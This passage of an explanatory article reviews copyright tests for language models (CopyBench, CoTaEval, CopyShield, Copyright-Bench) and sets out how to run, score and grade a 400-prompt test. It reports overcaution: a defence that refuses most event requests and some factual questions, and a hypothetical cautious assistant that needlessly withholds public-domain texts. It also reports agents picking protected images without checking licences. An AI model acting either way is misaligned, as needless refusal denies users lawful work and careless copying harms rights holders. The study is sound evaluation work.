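| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

MemFree, which blocks listed word sequences, removed nearly all the copied wording but left the copied plots and characters almost unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo copied less wording than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more plots and characters. In a test that measured only wording, both MemFree and GPT-4 Turbo would have looked like clear improvements.

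The Instruct version of Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained to follow instructions, copied less of everything. But its score on factual questions about the books fell from 40 to 30 out of 100, a loss to users that neither error rate would measure.

The measure of plot and character works only when the user wants something original. If a parent asks for a story about Elsa, her appearance in it isn't a failure. In 2026, He, Hayase and colleagues used the same measure to test Anchored Decoding. They point out that the measure doesn't suit news either, because two accurate reports of the same event will share people and events that nobody owns.

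CopyBench has no public-domain controls, and its cutoff date for excluding public-domain novels was out of date. Chen and colleagues removed novels published before 1923, but by 2024 everything published before 1929 was in the US public domain. If the list included a novel from 1925, the test would have counted lawful reuse as copying. Test sets of this kind need new labels every January, when more works enter the public domain.

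*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examines what a developer can do when a copyright owner objects to a finished model. Its test, CoTaEval, covers books and news articles that the model either memorized or received from a search. The test uses eight measures of similarity to the original text and also checks whether the model still produces correct facts, performs well generally and runs at a reasonable speed.

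No method did well on everything. System prompts helped but sometimes failed. Unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget a text, often reduced copying but damaged the model's knowledge. In the test on memorized news, the score for factual answers fell from about 40 to between 17 and 28. Another method steered the model away from the listed articles and kept its knowledge in ordinary use, but halved its speed.

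CoTaEval's main measure of copying is a "win rate", the chance that a method beats another randomly chosen method on a given example. Developers can use it to rank methods, but not to find out how often users will receive a copied article.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that results like these signal that a developer should fix something, but do not establish infringement, which also depends on defences such as fair use. Chen and colleagues say much the same about their own test.

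### Tests from 2026

In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used public-domain books as stand-ins for protected ones to avoid legal trouble. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on five novels, including *Dracula* and *Pride and Prejudice*, until it could recite long passages. They then tested each of three defences on 200 prompts to continue a passage, 200 requests to narrate an event and 200 short factual questions. A good defence would block the first two groups and let the model answer the questions.

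One defence used a classifier that read the model's internal activity and refused requests before the model wrote anything. Most of its apparent protection came from refusing to talk about the book. It blocked 84% of the 200 requests about events, and 16% of the factual questions. Of the 32 responses about events that it let through, one came too close to the book by the automatic measure, or about 3%, compared with 5% without any defence.

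The choice of what to block is also debatable. One forbidden request was to describe Jonathan Harker's first meeting with Count Dracula. Even if *Dracula* were still under copyright, an assistant could reasonably summarize that scene in its own words, as study guides do. CopyShield counts a refusal of this request as a success, but under many sensible rules it would be needless.

Assistants that carry out whole tasks can also infringe by using someone else's picture. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) had 11 models choose images for a commercial website, a T-shirt or cap, and an investor pitch. Half of the 200 images were free photographs from the US National Park Service, and half were from a commercial photo library. The team matched the two sets for subject and quality, so a model had to open a file's copyright notice to tell them apart.

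When the request didn't mention copyright, the models chose a protected image in about 38–50% of runs. Choosing at random would give about 50%, so the worst models did no better than chance. In nearly half of the failures the team examined, the model had never opened the notice. When reminded to respect copyright, the models chose a protected image in about 10–25% of runs.

The 176 people who did the same tasks chose protected images about 36% of the time without a reminder and almost never with one. When the request said not to worry about licences, people and open models chose protected images more often than when it didn't mention licences, but commercial models chose them less often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from about 38% to 20%, perhaps because any mention of licences prompted it to check.

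Every task in Copyright-Bench had a suitable free image, and the models completed more than 98% of the tasks. A company can use the same design whenever a lawful substitute exists, because neither copying nor refusing is justified in that case.

### A test with 400 prompts

A company could run a useful test of its assistant with 400 prompts. Suppose its rule is to withhold the full text of protected works, recite public-domain works, and write short private fan fiction and imitations of style without copying passages. Companies disagree about some of this, so the testers must fix the rule before they start. They then write 100 prompts of each kind:

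- **Protected text:** requests for full works, such as the lyrics of "American Pie".
- **Public-domain text:** requests for full works, such as "To Autumn".
- **Fan fiction:** requests such as a bedtime story about Elsa and the thunder.
- **Style:** requests such as a story about a ferry captain in the manner of Kazuo Ishiguro.

Each prompt should involve a different work, character or author, because ten versions of a request for "American Pie" mostly test one song. Testers should choose famous protected works, since a model can't recite what it never memorized, and pair each with a public-domain work of similar length and fame. If the assistant recites the public-domain works accurately and withholds the protected ones, it is probably following the rule. If it can't recite either, the test shows only that its memory is poor. Testers should also include works from 1930 and 1931, which fall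 on opposite sides of the US public-domain cutoff until the end of 2026.

Some of the protected-text prompts should run for several messages, with the user asking again or requesting one line at a time. A single message can't show whether the assistant gives in when a user persists.

#### Labelling the responses

A reader gives each response one or more of four labels:

- **Served:** the user got what the request asked for.
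- **Copied:** the response includes protected expression that the rule withholds.
- **Refused:** the assistant declined, or gave something else in place of what the user wanted.
- **Failed:** the assistant tried but got it wrong, for example by inventing a verse of Keats.

A good story about Elsa that includes a verse of "Let It Go" is both "served" and "copied". "Failed" needs to be a separate label because an assistant that makes up the words of "American Pie" hasn't copied the real lyrics but hasn't followed the rule either.

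Searching for stock phrases is an unreliable way to detect refusals. SHIELD searched for phrases such as "I apologize", which would miss an assistant that answers a request for "To Autumn" with a summary instead of the poem. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) calls this an indirect refusal, and its judge checks for irrelevant answers as well as open refusals. A phrase search can also overcount, because an assistant may apologize for a slow start and then recite the poem.

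#### Computing the two rates

The table gives invented results for two assistants, one cautious and one permissive. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither has any responses labelled "failed".

| Category | Cautious assistant | Permissive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Protected text | 3 copied | 36 copied |
| Public-domain text | 30 refused | 2 refused |
| Fan fiction | 5 refused, 2 copied | 1 refused, 1 copied |
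| Style | 1 refused | 1 copied |
| Total errors | 41 | 41 |

Wrongful copying is possible in every category except public-domain text, so the testers calculate its rate over the 300 requests in the other categories. The cautious assistant wrongfully copies in 5 of them (1.7%), and the permissive one in 38 (12.7%). Needless refusal is possible in every category except protected text, because the rule requires assistants to serve all the other requests. The cautious assistant refuses 36 of those 300 requests (12%), and the permissive one refuses 3 (1%).

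Both assistants score 359 out of 400 overall, or about 90%, which is slightly better than the best result on OpenAI's test. But the permissive assistant provides more than a third of the protected texts, which could ruin its maker, and the cautious one withholds nearly a third of the texts that anyone may copy.

The two rates also need to be broken down by category. The cautious assistant's needless refusal rate is 12% overall, but 30% for old texts and 3% for stories. This breakdown shows that its maker should leave the fiction rules alone and work on how the model recognizes publication dates.

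#### How certain the rates are

The cautious assistant copied 3 of 100 protected texts, but another 100 songs and books might have produced one copy or seven. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. The usual textbook formula works badly for rare events. Here it gives 3% plus or minus 3.3 points, and a rate can't be below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

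Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.03 and n = 100, the formula becomes

(0.0492 ± 0.0386) ÷ 1.0384

which gives a range from about 1% to 8.5%. The company can't honestly promise that its assistant copies only 3% of the time. It also can't claim to beat a rival that copied 7 of 100, whose range is about 3.4% to 13.7%. The 30 refusals in 100 give a range of 22% to 40%, so that problem is real whatever the exact figure.

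If an assistant copied nothing in 100 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%. To bring that upper limit below 1%, the company would need to test about 380 different protected works and find no copying. The same caution applies to the results for human participants in Copyright-Bench. If the 176 participants were spread evenly over the 12 combinations of task and instruction, each percentage comes from about 15 people, and the true rate could be 20% even if the result was 0 out of 15.

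These ranges account only for chance in which works the testers chose. They don't correct for a test set of unusually famous songs or for labeling mistakes.

### How far to trust the grader

Text matching is the most reliable way to find copied wording. It takes little compute, it produces the same result every time, and anyone can check a match against the original. Testers can use the 50-token minimum from memorization research for long passages, but they need a shorter minimum for choruses.

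Matching is much worse at finding paraphrase. Wahle (2026), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, reports that plagiarism checkers such as Turnitin often missed text that software had paraphrased. People trying to detect it averaged about 78%, and one neural detector scored 73%.

Comparing meaning instead of words may not solve this. CopyShield's automatic measure turns two passages into lists of numbers and checks how similar the lists are. When the model ran without any defence, the measure flagged 5% of its answers about events in the novels. Three human readers looked at 50 of those answers, and at least two of them saw a copyright risk in 48%. The readers agreed fairly well, so the automatic measure probably missed most of what they noticed. Their judgments were not legal rulings, though, and only one of them was studying law.

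A style test has the opposite problem because it can flag imitation that the law allows. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a framework for assessing borrowed style under EU law. In the Ishiguro request, the user asked for a close resemblance in style, which is lawful, so a high similarity score should only prompt someone to check for borrowed scenes and sentences.

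Many testers now use a language model as the judge because it can detect plot events and indirect refusals, but it makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues compared their automatic check for plot events with human labels. The check found 87% of the events that people found, but about a third of the events it reported weren't there. Matching characters' names was far more accurate, with 93% of reported matches correct.

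False alarms matter most when copying is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of copied responses and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In 1,000 responses with a true copying rate of 3%, it flags 27 of the 30 copies and about 48 of the 970 clean responses. The measured rate is 7.5%, two and a half times the true one, and nearly two-thirds of the flags are wrong. If the testers know the judge's error rates from a check against people, they can correct the total:

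true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

That gives (0.075 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3%. The correction fixes the total but can't identify which responses were copies.

Scoring a response several times with the same judge, as OpenAI does, reduces random variation but not consistent errors. If GPT-5 Thinking wrongly treats a 1930 poem as copyrighted, all five of its scores may reward a refusal. OpenAI's researchers reduced this risk by writing sample responses for every prompt, having people label them, and checking that the grader's scores matched the labels. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own responses and came first, ahead of a newer model. That may be a coincidence, and a judge from another company would help show whether it is.

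The best way to grade a test of 400 responses is to have two people label every response separately and then discuss their disagreements. This would take them a few days at most if software finds the long matches. A company that tests every new version on thousands of prompts will need a model judge, but people should still read every response it flags as copied and a random sample of those it passes. Without that sample, nobody would discover a paraphrased chapter that both the software and the judge missed.
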